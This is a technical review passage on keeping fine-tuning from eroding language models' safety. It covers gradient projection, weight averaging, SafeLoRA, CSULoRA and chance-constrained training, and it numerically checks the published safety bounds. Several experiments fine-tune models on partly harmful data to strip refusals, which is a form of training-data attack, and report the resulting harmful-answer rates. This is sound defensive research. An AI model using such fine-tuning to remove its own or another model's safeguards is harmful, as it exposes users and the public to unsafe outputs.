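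## Changing fine-tuning updates so that they do not reduce safety

Ordinary fine-tuning uses neither a reward model nor a cost model, so Safe RLHF and related methods don't apply to it directly. But a developer can change the gradient steps during training or correct the weights afterwards. Ordinary training settings come first, because they take almost no effort to change and can cause much of the loss of safety.

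### Training settings and weight averaging

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless Dolly instructions. They sent it the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe. With common training settings, 15.96% of the answers were unsafe. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each update, and trained for longer when the steps were smaller. The best combination reduced the rate to 4.62%. The model's score on MT-Bench, where another language model rates answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89.

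Averaging the weights during training reduced the rate further, to 2.70%, with an MT-Bench score of 4.33. The published rule is

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights after step $t$, $\bar\theta_t$ is the running average and $\eta$ is the share of the old average that each update keeps. The description of the set-up gives $\eta$ as 0.1, and the comparison of different values gives 0.25 for the same result. Neither value fits the explanation that averaging retains the original model. After ten updates with $\eta=0.25$, the original weights make up less than one millionth of the average. The software may do something other than the formula, such as mixing in the original weights at every step.

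A simpler version mixes the finished model with the original once. Kim and colleagues also tried this and found that they could control the unsafe rate while usefulness stayed fairly steady. For a LoRA adapter, this is the same as multiplying the whole adapter by a number below one.

The effect was larger on two smaller models. Tuned settings cut the rate from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3, while averaging cut it to 3.1% and 1.5%. Averaging helped much less with disguised harmful requests, of which Qwen still answered 70.6%, compared with 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The tuned settings also reduced the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered from 80.5% to 74.8%, while averaging reduced it only to 80.0%.

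Penalising distance from the original weights reduced the unsafe rate only from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and left it at 18.46% on Alpaca. The penalty may have been too weak, since larger weight changes generally went with more unsafe answers in these experiments. But it also penalises changes in every direction equally, while the gradient methods below assume that only some directions reduce safety. The comparisons supporting those methods use one fixed set of training settings for the ordinary baseline, so they don't show how much safety the methods would add to a well-tuned run.

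### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Gradient projection computes the task gradient $g_{task}$ and the safety gradient $g_{safe}$ at every step. If their dot product is negative, it replaces the task gradient with

$$g = g_{task} - \frac{g_{task}\cdot g_{safe}}{\|g_{safe}\|^2}\; g_{safe}.$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights, with task gradient $g_{task}=(1, 0)$ and safety gradient $g_{safe}=(-0.8, 0.6)$. Their dot product is −0.8, so the corrected gradient is $(1,0)+0.8\,(-0.8, 0.6)=(0.36, 0.48)$. Its dot product with the safety gradient is zero, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss almost unchanged, but reduces the task loss only 36% as much as the original step would have.

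Researchers in continual learning, which trains one model on a series of tasks, developed this correction to stop the model from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. Kim and colleagues tested one version, A-GEM, with a stored set of safety examples. It cut Llama's unsafe rate to 0.58%, lower than averaging did, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.81 and the model answered only 67.6% of harmless prompts.

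SafeGrad, the method in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, computes its safety gradient from the KL divergence between the model being trained and a safe model, rather than from the probability of fixed refusals. If training starts from that safe model, the divergence and its gradient are both zero at first, so the correction can begin only after the model has started to drift.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, project away several directions instead of one. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), uses singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix's gradient, itself a matrix, into directions ranked by strength. The safety gradient was nearly low-rank in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where its ten strongest directions made up 85% of its squared size, compared with 45% for the mathematics gradient and 35%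 for the code gradient. Some of this difference may arise because refusals are short and each token adds at most one direction to a matrix's gradient.

The main directions from a single safety example also overlapped by more than 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those from a full batch. SPF therefore uses one example throughout training, in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the assistant declines. Each step works as follows:

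1. Compute the task gradient on a batch of training data and the safety gradient on the one example.
2. If their dot product is zero or positive, apply the task gradient unchanged.
3. Otherwise, find the $k$ strongest output directions of the safety gradient in each weight matrix, write them as the columns of $U_k$, and replace the task gradient $G_{task}$ with $G_{task}-U_kU_k^{T}G_{task}$.

The third step removes all of the update's changes along those $k$ directions, including harmless ones. Little is lost when $k$ is small, since ten directions are about 0.2% of those in a matrix with 4,096 rows. Values of $k$ from 10 to 20 worked best for Llama, and accuracy in mathematics fell when $k$ was 100 or more.

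Zhang and colleagues trained three models for five epochs (full passes through the data) and tested them on the prompts that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had compiled. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Before training | Maths, ordinary | Maths, SPF | Code, ordinary | Code, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
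| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 34.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.5% |

Llama solved 84.7% of the mathematics problems with SPF and 84.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. When the training data consisted of 100 harmful examples, Llama's rate was 1.9% with SPF and 95.5% without it. Longer training weakened every defence in the comparison except SPF. With the strongest of the other defences, Llama's rate rose from 4.6% after five epochs on the harmful examples to 26.4% after twenty.

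SPF made Mistral much safer than it had been before training, which is surprising because removing harmful components should at best preserve the original level of safety. Zhang and colleagues point out that SPF leaves steps unchanged when they happen to agree with the safety gradient, which may explain the gain. The models may also have learned to refuse more requests of every kind. The evaluation can't rule this out because it covered the trained tasks and general knowledge but not harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The results also include no measure of variation between runs.

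The projection makes the gradient orthogonal to the safety directions, but the experiments used AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. In the two-weight example, the first AdamW step would change both weights by nearly equal amounts instead of in proportion to (0.36, 0.48), and the safety loss would rise again. Zhang and colleagues prove their bound on the total rise in safety loss for plain gradient steps, not for AdamW.

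### Estimating a safe direction from two models

Another group of methods needs no safety examples. A developer usually has both the base model and the aligned model, meaning the one after safety training. The difference between them,

$$V = W_{aligned} - W_{base},$$

gives a rough estimate, for each weight matrix, of the directions in which safety training moved the model.

*SafeLoRA* (2024) projects each layer's update in a finished adapter onto the directions in $V$ and replaces the original update with the projected one if their similarity falls below a threshold. *AsFT* applies a similar idea during training by penalizing the part of the update that is orthogonal to the alignment direction. In its experiments, moving the weights along this direction preserved safety, while moving them orthogonally to it quickly made the model harmful.

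Gradient projection methods such as SafeGrad and SPF block only a few update directions, whereas SafeLoRA and AsFT suppress all but a limited set, the directions that safety training used. Learning a new skill probably requires changes in other directions too, so SafeLoRA and AsFT are more likely to stop the model from learning its task.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, try to avoid this by shrinking the suspect parts of a finished adapter instead of deleting them. A weight matrix turns inputs into outputs, so they estimate alignment directions on both sides of it. Each update then splits into four blocks: one inside both sets of directions, two inside only one set, and one outside both. The first block stays as it is. For every other block $b$, the method multiplies the update by

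$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_b}, \qquad \lambda_b = \frac{E_b}{E_{in} + 0.05\,E_{total}},$$

where $E_b$ is the block's squared size, $E_{in}$ that of the block inside both sets, and $E_{total}$ that of the whole update. This is the exact solution to a problem that weighs closeness to the original update against the size of the suspect blocks.

If the inside block has 40% of the total squared size and the others have 20% each, the method keeps 69% of each suspect block. If the block outside both sets has 85% and the other three have 5% each, the method keeps 11% of that block. The shrinkage therefore adapts to each layer, and the developer doesn't have to choose a threshold.

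In the experiments, 5% of the 20,000 training examples were unsafe and the rest taught the models to follow detailed instructions. The researchers measured safety with AdvBench and usefulness with IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions.

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B, unsafe | Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | Gemma-3-4B, unsafe | Gemma-3-4B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
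| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

With the same default threshold, SafeLoRA worked on Gemma but failed completely on Llama, which is a good argument against using a fixed threshold. CSULoRA restored safety in both models but kept only about 60% of Llama's improvement on IFEval.

The evidence is still limited. Each result comes from a single training run, and the safety test looks for refusal phrases without checking whether an answer is harmful. The comparison also lacks an adapter shrunk evenly in all directions. Mixing in the original weights shrinks the update this way and worked for Kim and colleagues, so some of CSULoRA's benefit may come from making the update smaller. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that $V$ may mix safety with other things the model learned, and they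 present the method as a practical correction with no formal guarantee.

### Keeping a layer's outputs fixed

A developer can also protect a layer's response to particular prompts. Suppose the columns of $X$ are the inputs that a layer receives when the safe model refuses harmful requests. A weight change $\Delta$ with $\Delta X=0$ leaves the layer's output for those inputs unchanged. The training software enforces this approximately by finding the directions in which the recorded inputs hardly vary and restricting each update to them.

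Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, use this projection but argue that controlling weights isn't enough, because a layer's output also changes when its inputs, or activations, change. Their method, CWAC, also penalizes changes to internal features active during refusals. They identify these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into simpler components.

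The argument applies to methods that constrain only some of the weight matrices, including CWAC's projection, which covers one kind of matrix in each layer. It doesn't show that all weight constraints must fail, because activations for a given prompt can't change unless some weights do. Peng and colleagues report lower harm scores for CWAC than for competing defences on four models.

Null-space policy optimisation uses the same algebra to protect general ability during safety training. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) restricts safety training to changes that preserve the model's behaviour on recorded inputs from general tasks. The paper reports better safety on seven benchmarks with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. If a release candidate has already regressed in safety, this kind of training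 might repair it without undoing the improvement that justified the release.

### Training under a limit on the share of examples that worsen

Plain projection does not track how much safety the model has already lost. Each step may reduce safety slightly, through noise or the curvature of the loss, and later steps are not designed to recover it. Entesari and Fazlyab add feedback about this lost safety to their chance-constrained method, which allows at most a share $\alpha$ of the safety examples to worsen by more than $\tau$.

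For training, they replace the count of violations with a smooth or piecewise linear function $\phi$ that is at least 1 for every violation and never negative. Training then has to satisfy

$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\big(\Delta\ell_i-\tau\big)-\alpha \;\le\; 0,$$

where $\Delta\ell_i$ is the loss in log-probability of the safe answer to example $i$. Since $\phi$ never undercounts, any model that meets this condition also meets the original limit on the same examples. One choice for $\phi(z)$ is $e^{\beta z}$. The experiments use the ramp $\max(0,\,1+\beta z)$, where $\beta$ sets the slope.

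The next part of the method comes from control theory. If $d$ is the direction in which the weights move, it must satisfy the barrier condition

$$\nabla g(\theta)\cdot d \;\le\; -\kappa\, g(\theta),$$

with $\kappa$ a positive constant. At the limit, $g$ is zero and must not increase. Below the limit, $g$ may rise, but more slowly as the remaining room shrinks. Above it, $g$ has to fall at a rate proportional to the excess, so earlier losses are corrected.

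Among all directions that meet the condition, the algorithm picks the one closest to the ordinary fine-tuning step. With $L$ as the fine-tuning loss, the answer is

$$d = -\nabla L-\lambda\nabla g, \qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\kappa g-\nabla g\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right).$$

If the ordinary step already meets the condition, $\lambda$ is zero and the step is unchanged. At each step, the software estimates $\nabla L$ from ten training examples, estimates $g$ and $\nabla g$ from ten safety examples, computes $d$, and moves the weights by $\eta d$.

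Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa=1/\eta$, which makes the update exactly PCPO's L2 projection, with $\nabla g$ as the cost gradient $a$ and $g$ as the current excess $b$. In the earlier two-weight example, an ordinary step of (0.2, 0) with 0.05 to spare would again become (0.158, −0.056). The method differs from PCPO in taking an ordinary gradient step instead of a step to the edge of a trust region, and in constraining a bound on a violation rate instead of an expected cost. A smaller $\kappa$ would make the method more gradual. At $\kappa=0.1/\eta$, one step could use only a tenth of the remaining room.

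The barrier argument assumes exact values of $g$ and its gradient. Ten examples give only a rough estimate of a 5% violation rate, since a single violation is 10% of the batch. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a small buffer to $g$ to allow for this noise. Their experiments also use AdamW, so the actual step can differ from the one the formula gives, as it can with SPF.

The settings in the main experiments make the limit much stricter than it appears. With $\tau=0.1$ and $\beta=10$, the ramp simplifies:

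$$\max\big(0,\;1+10(\Delta\ell_i-0.1)\big)=\max(0,\;10\,\Delta\ell_i).$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, the condition then limits the average worsening, counting improvements as zero, to 0.005 nats. The earlier candidate that worsens by 1.2 nats on 5% of examples exceeds this training limit twelvefold, and a uniform worsening of 0.09 nats would exceed it too. This closes both gaps in the original constraint, but the experiments therefore tested a strict limit on one-sided average worsening. The ramp gives every worsened example equal weight, however small or severe the worsening, so the results provide little evidence about the benefit of concentrating on the worst cases.

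The choice of $\beta$ can also make the reference model violate the ramp condition. An unchanged model has $\Delta\ell_i=0$ on every example, so it satisfies the condition only if $1-\beta\tau\le\alpha$. With $\tau=0$, training would have to make the model safer than the reference before any step could satisfy the condition.

### How well the limit held

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method with deliberately contaminated training data. They first trained three models on 5,000 prompts with safe answers to produce the aligned reference models. They then fine-tuned each one for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful. The ordinary tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, and solving grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They used a classifier to score answers to 700 new harmful prompts and measured task accuracy on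 200 questions.

The mathematics results for Qwen-3.5-4B show the trade-off most clearly. The ranges are standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Version | Harmful-response rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.430 | 0.280 |
| Aligned reference | 0.350 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.637 ± 0.047 | 0.633 ± 0.064 |
| SafeGrad | 0.495 ± 0.026 | 0.542 ± 0.083 |
| SafeLoRA | 0.358 ± 0.012 | 0.135 ± 0.005 |
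| AsFT | 0.348 ± 0.006 | 0.138 ± 0.016 |
| Chance-constrained | 0.360 ± 0.052 | 0.267 ± 0.110 |

The chance-constrained method kept the average harm rate within one percentage point of the reference but lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning. It raised accuracy by about 10 points over the reference, compared with 46 for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model did no better than it had before safety training. SafeLoRA and AsFT also kept the harm rate close to the reference, but the model learned nothing, as their restriction to alignment directions would suggest. With SafeGrad, the model learned most of the task, but the harm rate rose by 14.5 points.

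The harm rate had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across the three seeds, so a developer with a tolerance of one point couldn't count on any particular run to pass, even though the average would narrowly pass. In a separate comparison on the same task, the method reached a harm rate of 0.303 with an accuracy of only 0.140, below the reference.

Accuracy and safety conflicted less on easier tasks. On film reviews, the same Qwen model reached 95.7% accuracy with a harm rate of 0.340 when constrained, compared with 97.3% and 0.546 after ordinary fine-tuning. The news results were similar, except that the constrained model was slightly more accurate than the unconstrained one.

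Fine-tuning on data that is half harmful is an extreme attack. At a 5% share, the closest to an ordinary release, the chance-constrained method had a harm rate of 0.386 and a mathematics accuracy of 0.395, while SafeGrad had a harm rate of 0.415 and an accuracy of 0.623. A developer might well prefer SafeGrad's balance, but both methods would fail a tolerance of one point. The benchmark has no run on entirely harmless data, which is what most developers intend to train on. Entesari and Fazlyab also tuned their own method on one of the nine combinations of model and task, but took the competing methods' settings from the original papers where they could.

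The extra safety training in this benchmark raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 0.553 to 0.786, perhaps because the safe answers in the training set included few refusals. During later fine-tuning on mathematics, the chance-constrained method kept the rate at 0.794, close to the reference as intended, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost four in five prompts. An absolute ceiling on this rate would have ruled out both versions.

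More seriously, limiting the surrogate did not limit the rise in harmful behaviour when fine-tuning started from a safer reference model. Antibody, a method that changes the initial safety training, gave Qwen-3.5-4B a harm rate of 0.204. Fine-tuning that model under the chance constraint raised the rate by at least 14 percentage points, to between 0.347 and 0.378 on the three tasks. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the log-probabilities of their safety answers did not capture all of the extra safety, and that their settings, which they had not adjusted for the new reference, may have been too loose.

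The method roughly doubles the time per training step because it needs a second gradient. SafeGrad took about 2.4 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and AsFT took nearly four times as long. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried a changing multiplier, like the one in Safe RLHF, that avoids calculating a separate gradient. With this multiplier, task accuracy was about the same, but the harm rate on mathematics was 0.380 instead of 0.303.

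The table below compares the methods. The failures show where each method is weak, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the research teams used different models, judges and shares of harmful data.

| Method | Stage | Extra data or models | What it limits | Cost | Known failures and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned settings | During training | None | Size and noise of each step | Several trial runs | Unsafe rates of 13% and 18% remained on two small models |
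| Weight averaging | During or after training | Original weights | Movement away from the original model | One more copy of the weights | Qwen still answered most disguised requests |
| SafeGrad | During training | Safety prompts and a safe model | Conflict with the safety gradient | About 2.4 times the step time | Harm rose by 14.5 points in the mathematics test |
| SPF | During training | One refusal example | Movement along the main safety directions | 28% more processor time | No test of over-refusal or of variation between runs |
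| SafeLoRA | After training | Base and aligned weights | Movement outside the alignment directions | No retraining | Failed on Llama-3.2-3B; prevented Qwen from learning mathematics |
| AsFT | During training | Base and aligned weights | Movement outside the alignment direction | Nearly four times the step time | Prevented Qwen from learning mathematics |
| CSULoRA | After training | Base and aligned weights | The same movement, in proportion to its size | No retraining | One run per model; safety test only detects refusals |
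| Chance-constrained | During training | Prompts with safe answers | Loss of probability for those answers | Twice the step time | Did not preserve a safer reference; accuracy varied widely between seeds |

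## What the training-time bounds promise in numbers

CPO, PCPO, SPF and the trade-off theory of Chen and colleagues all have theorems that limit how much safety a model can lose during training. How useful those limits are depends on the size of their constants, so a developer should calculate each limit numerically before relying on it.

### The CPO and PCPO bounds, token by token

Achiam and colleagues prove that one exact CPO update can exceed the cost limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, a step size $\delta$ of 0.01 and a maximum cost advantage $\epsilon_C$ of 0.1, this is

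$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 0.1}{0.01^2}\approx 140.$$

If each token's cost is at most 1, the largest possible discounted cost is $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The theorem allows an excess of 140, so it rules nothing out. The bound is even looser relative to the possible cost if a judge scores only the finished response as 0 or 1, because the total cost then can't exceed 1.

PCPO shares this bound. For a policy that already breaks the limit, Yang and colleagues derive a larger PCPO bound, which is about 330 with the violation term of 0.045 from the earlier two-weight example. Canary's bound on its tail condition is no better. At these settings, with a 5% limit on high-cost runs, one term of the bound that Tangri and Calliess derive is at least 56,000, but the bounded quantity can't exceed 47,500 when total costs lie between 0 and 100.

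The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is the main reason the excess is so large. An unusual token changes the text that every later token depends on, and each of those later tokens can add to the cost. If $\epsilon_C$ stayed at 0.1, $\delta$ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to reduce the excess from 140 to 1. $\epsilon_C$ would also shrink if the policy barely changed in any state, but it is a maximum over all states, so a limit on the average KL divergence doesn't control it.

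Language model training often uses no discount ($\gamma = 1$). *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the classical bound is then undefined, because $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes infinite, and derives a replacement for responses of finite length. Even for finite responses, the older bounds grow with the square of the response length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a 4,096-token response with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each token. The classical bound on the surrogate's error is then 1,677, although the largest possible reward is 1.

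The tighter bounds in that paper depend on the largest divergence at any token, which PPO's clipping can't control. Its method therefore excludes a whole response from the update if any part breaks the trust region. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights each token's divergence by how much of the response remains, with stricter limits on early tokens and a running budget for divergence over the response so far. Both papers are about reward, but this weighting would suit a safety limit well, since fine-tuning does much of its damage to refusals in the first few tokens.

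### Treating a whole response as one action

A developer can avoid the error term by treating the whole response as a single action. The state is then just the prompt, and nothing follows the action, so $\gamma$ can be zero, which makes the error term zero.

CPO's error comes from using the current policy's state frequencies in place of the new policy's. When the only states are prompts, the model doesn't influence them, so the frequencies are identical and the surrogate equals the new policy's true expected cost. The argument fails for an agent that issues several commands, because its states include the computer's replies, which depend on what the model did earlier.

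The meaning of $\delta$ also depends on whether an action is a single token or a whole response. The KL divergence of a response is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. For a 500-token answer, a limit of 0.01 nats per response allows an average of 0.00002 nats per token. If the limit is instead 0.01 nats per token, the whole response can diverge by up to 5 nats, which is enough to raise the chance of an unsafe answer from 1% to 100%.

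Other errors remain even at $\gamma=0$, including one from the linear estimate of the safety regression. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and an update raises the log-odds of complying by 1.01. The linear estimate of the new rate is 2.0%, but the true rate is 2.7%. If the log-odds rise by 3, the estimate is 4.0% and the true rate is 17%.

Sampling adds another error. To estimate the new policy's cost from the old policy's responses, the software weights each response by how much more likely the new policy makes it. If every token in a 500-token response becomes 1% more likely, its weight is about 145, so a few responses can dominate the estimate. The judge can also mislabel responses, and users may send prompts unlike those in training.

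### From KL divergence to a failure rate

There is a more direct way to limit the damage, which compares two finished models and ignores how training got from one to the other. Let $p$ be the reference release's probability of an unsafe response, $q$ the candidate's, and $D$ the KL divergence of the candidate's responses from the reference's. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any set of responses, including the set that the judge calls unsafe:

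$$|q-p|\le\sqrt{D/2}.$$

To guarantee at most one extra percentage point of failure, the developer needs $D\le 2\times 0.01^2=0.0002$ nats.

A sharper result uses the starting failure rate. Labelling responses safe or unsafe merges all possible responses into two groups, and merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence. The divergence between the two pairs of probabilities is therefore at most $D$:

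$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\; D.$$

The largest $q$ that satisfies this is the highest possible failure rate. The table gives it for a reference release that fails 1% of the time and for one that fails 6.2% of the time, as the original Llama did in Guo and colleagues' tests.

| KL divergence per response (nats) | From 1%, by Pinsker | From 1%, sharper bound | From 6.2%, sharper bound |
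|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.0039 | 5.4% | 2.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 8% | 19% |
| 1 | 72% | 36% | 59% |

For a model that starts at 1%, the sharper bound permits about 20 times as much divergence as Pinsker's for the same one-point tolerance.

These are worst cases, which a candidate reaches only if training does nothing except make unsafe responses more likely, all by the same factor. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes wording, length and formatting, so two models can be 1 nat apart and fail equally often.

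The bound depends on the order of the two models in the KL divergence. The table uses the divergence of the new model from the old one, as CPO does. If a developer measured 1 nat in the opposite direction, the failure rate could rise from 1% to 65% instead of 36%.

The inequality also applies to averages over a safety battery, provided all three quantities are averaged over the same prompts. The averaged inequality doesn't protect individual prompts. If the reference gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time, making that answer certain takes $\ln 100=4.6$ nats. The candidate in the earlier example failed 13 of 330 malware prompts, and 13 such reversals would take an average of only 0.18 nats across the battery.

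A KL penalty during training usually covers only the training prompts. If those contain no harmful requests, a small divergence on them doesn't guarantee anything about refusals, so the developer has to measure the divergence on the safety battery.

The responses must also come from the sampling settings that users will get. Suppose the probability of opening with a refusal falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but if the software always picks the most likely opening, the model goes from always refusing to always complying.

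### How far fine-tuning moves a model

Few fine-tuning studies seem to publish the KL divergence of whole responses to their safety prompts, which would allow a direct comparison. *Trust Region Masking* assumes a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, which adds up to 0.41 nats over 4,096 tokens. Under the sharper bound, a 1% failure rate could then rise to about 19%. That is a weak guarantee, but the classical bound gave none under the same assumption.

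If the answers came from ordinary sampling, putting the published failure rates from before and after training into the inequality gives a minimum for how far the model moved. The first three runs in this table are from Guo and colleagues, and the last two are from Zhang and colleagues.

| Training run | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Least possible KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 44.8% | 0.59 |
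| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights, 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 75.4% | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 7.3% | 9.1% | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.61 |

The real distances were probably much larger, since training on Alpaca or code also changes how a model words its answers. A candidate that refuses just as reliably in a new style could easily be several nats from its predecessor, so it would exceed a limit of 0.004 nats and be rejected.

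A strict limit doesn't have to stop the model from learning, however, because it applies only to the prompts on which the developer measures the divergence. In principle, a model can change freely on coding questions while staying almost identical on requests for malware. The chance-constrained experiments on mathematics suggest that achieving this in practice can be difficult.

### SPF's theorem on safety drift

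Even when SPF removes the conflicting part of every update, curvature in the safety loss can cause some drift, which Zhang and colleagues limit. They assume plain gradient steps that are exactly orthogonal to the safety gradient. Let $L_s$ and $L_u$ be the maximum curvatures of the safety and task losses, $\eta$ the learning rate (at most $1/L_u$), $\sigma_u^2$ the variance of the task gradient between batches, and $T$ the number of steps. The expected rise in the safety loss is then at most

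$$L_s\,\eta\,\big(\text{fall in task loss}\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}L_s L_u\,\eta^3\, T\sigma_u^2.$$

The proof uses the fact that each update is orthogonal to the safety gradient. Only curvature can then raise the safety loss, by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}L_s\eta^2$ times the squared length of the projected gradient at each step. The fall in task loss limits the sum of these squared lengths.

Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002. If the task loss falls by 1 nat, the first term is $0.00002\,L_s$. A safety-loss curvature of 100 would limit the rise to 0.002 nats, which is negligible. But the theorem allows the task loss to have a curvature of up to 50,000 at this learning rate, and if the safety loss were equally curved, the limit would be 1 nat, enough to reduce the probability of a refusal from 0.99 to 0.36. The paper gives no measurement of either curvature.

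The noise term also appears too small. If the task loss is completely flat, $L_u$ is zero and the loss never falls, so the formula gives zero drift. But noisy gradients would still move the weights at random, which could raise a curved safety loss. The proof bounds the full gradient, then applies that bound to the noisier batch gradient. Correcting this adds $\tfrac{1}{2}L_s\eta^2T\sigma_u^2$, which is at least as large as the published noise term.

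The assumption of exact orthogonality matters more. SPF removes only the strongest directions of one stored example's gradient. In Llama, removing ten directions leaves up to 39% of the safety gradient's length, and removing twenty leaves up to 28%. An update can still act on that remainder, with an effect proportional to $\eta$. The theorem leaves out this effect, and its limit for a single step is proportional to $\eta^2$. Because $\eta$ is 0.00002, the omitted effect could easily be larger than the limit.

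A developer can estimate the curvature at one set of weights by repeatedly calculating gradients, and can estimate the noise by comparing batches. But the theorem requires the maximum curvature over the whole region that training passes through, and checking individual points can only underestimate it. Guo and colleagues' sharpness measurements show how quickly such values can change during fine-tuning.

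A companion theorem addresses how much usefulness is lost under SPF. If SPF removes $k$ of the $r$ directions in a weight matrix, its convergence bound grows by a factor of $r/(r-k)$, which is a 0.24% increase for ten directions out of 4,096. The theorem assumes that the removed directions are random relative to the task gradient, but SPF was designed because the two often conflict. The measured accuracy is better support for the claim that SPF reduces usefulness only slightly.

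### Bounds from safety data and from weight distance

Chen and colleagues also limit the safety loss when a developer adds safety examples to the training objective with weight $\lambda$. They define the safety gap as the amount by which the model's loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible loss. At the exact optimum,

$$\text{safety gap}\;\le\;\frac{2C}{\lambda}+\text{terms for any mismatch in the safety data}.$$

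The mismatch terms apply when the developer no longer has the original safety data and uses a substitute. They disappear if the substitute has the same prompts and answers as the original.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the target answers in both sets, and that a constant $C$ bounds the log-probability of every possible response. The paper writes the second assumption as an upper bound, which any model satisfies because log-probabilities are never positive. The proof needs a bound on their absolute value, so every possible response must have a probability of at least $e^{-C}$.

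With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, at least one 100-token response must have a probability of $32{,}000^{-100}$ or less, so $C$ is at least 1,037 nats. At $\lambda=0.9$, the highest value in the paper's trade-off experiment, the first term is about 2,300 nats. Reducing it to 0.01 nats would require a $\lambda$ above 200,000. The mismatch terms also contain $C$, so a 1% difference between the two distributions of prompts adds about 41 nats.

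Some of this looseness is avoidable. Before introducing $C$, the proof uses the difference between two task losses, divided by $\lambda$. A developer could estimate both losses and get a smaller number. The theorem would still assume perfect optimisation and have no term for the error from learning on a finite sample.

The experiments support the direction of the results better than their size. Chen and colleagues used Orca in place of the safety data and compared two substitutes for it with identical instructions. One had answers from GPT-4, which also generated Orca's answers, and the other had answers from an older OpenAI model. The substitute with GPT-4 answers preserved the original behaviour better, as the mismatch terms predict. The paper does not estimate $C$.

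The other bound, $L\epsilon$ for weights kept within a distance $\epsilon$ of the reference release, depends on the steepest slope $L$ within that distance. For a model with eight billion weights, a search can find steep places but can't confirm that it has found the steepest, so any practical estimate of $L$ may be too low. In the experiments, the safety loss stayed low with this approach, but the model learned less of its new task than it did with safety data.

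The matching theorem for usefulness seems to lack the condition that $\epsilon$ is large enough to allow a full gradient step. The improvement it guarantees depends on the task gradient and the curvature but not directly on $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is so small that the model can hardly change, the model can't improve by a fixed amount.

### Where training departs from the proofs

All these theorems describe a cleaner procedure than the one that developers run.

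| The proof assumes | What training does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The true cost surrogate | Uses a straight-line estimate | CPO's line search catches some of the error on sampled data; PCPO has no line search |
| Exact costs and gradients | Estimates them from small batches | At a true violation rate of 5%, 60% of ten-example batches contain no violation |
| An exact solution | Stops the conjugate gradient method early, or uses AdamW | The step can differ from the one in the theorem |
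| Limits on one update, or constant curvature | Makes thousands of updates | Small errors can build up |
| A loss or cost that represents safety | Scores stored refusals or uses a cost model | The number can hold steady while behaviour gets worse |

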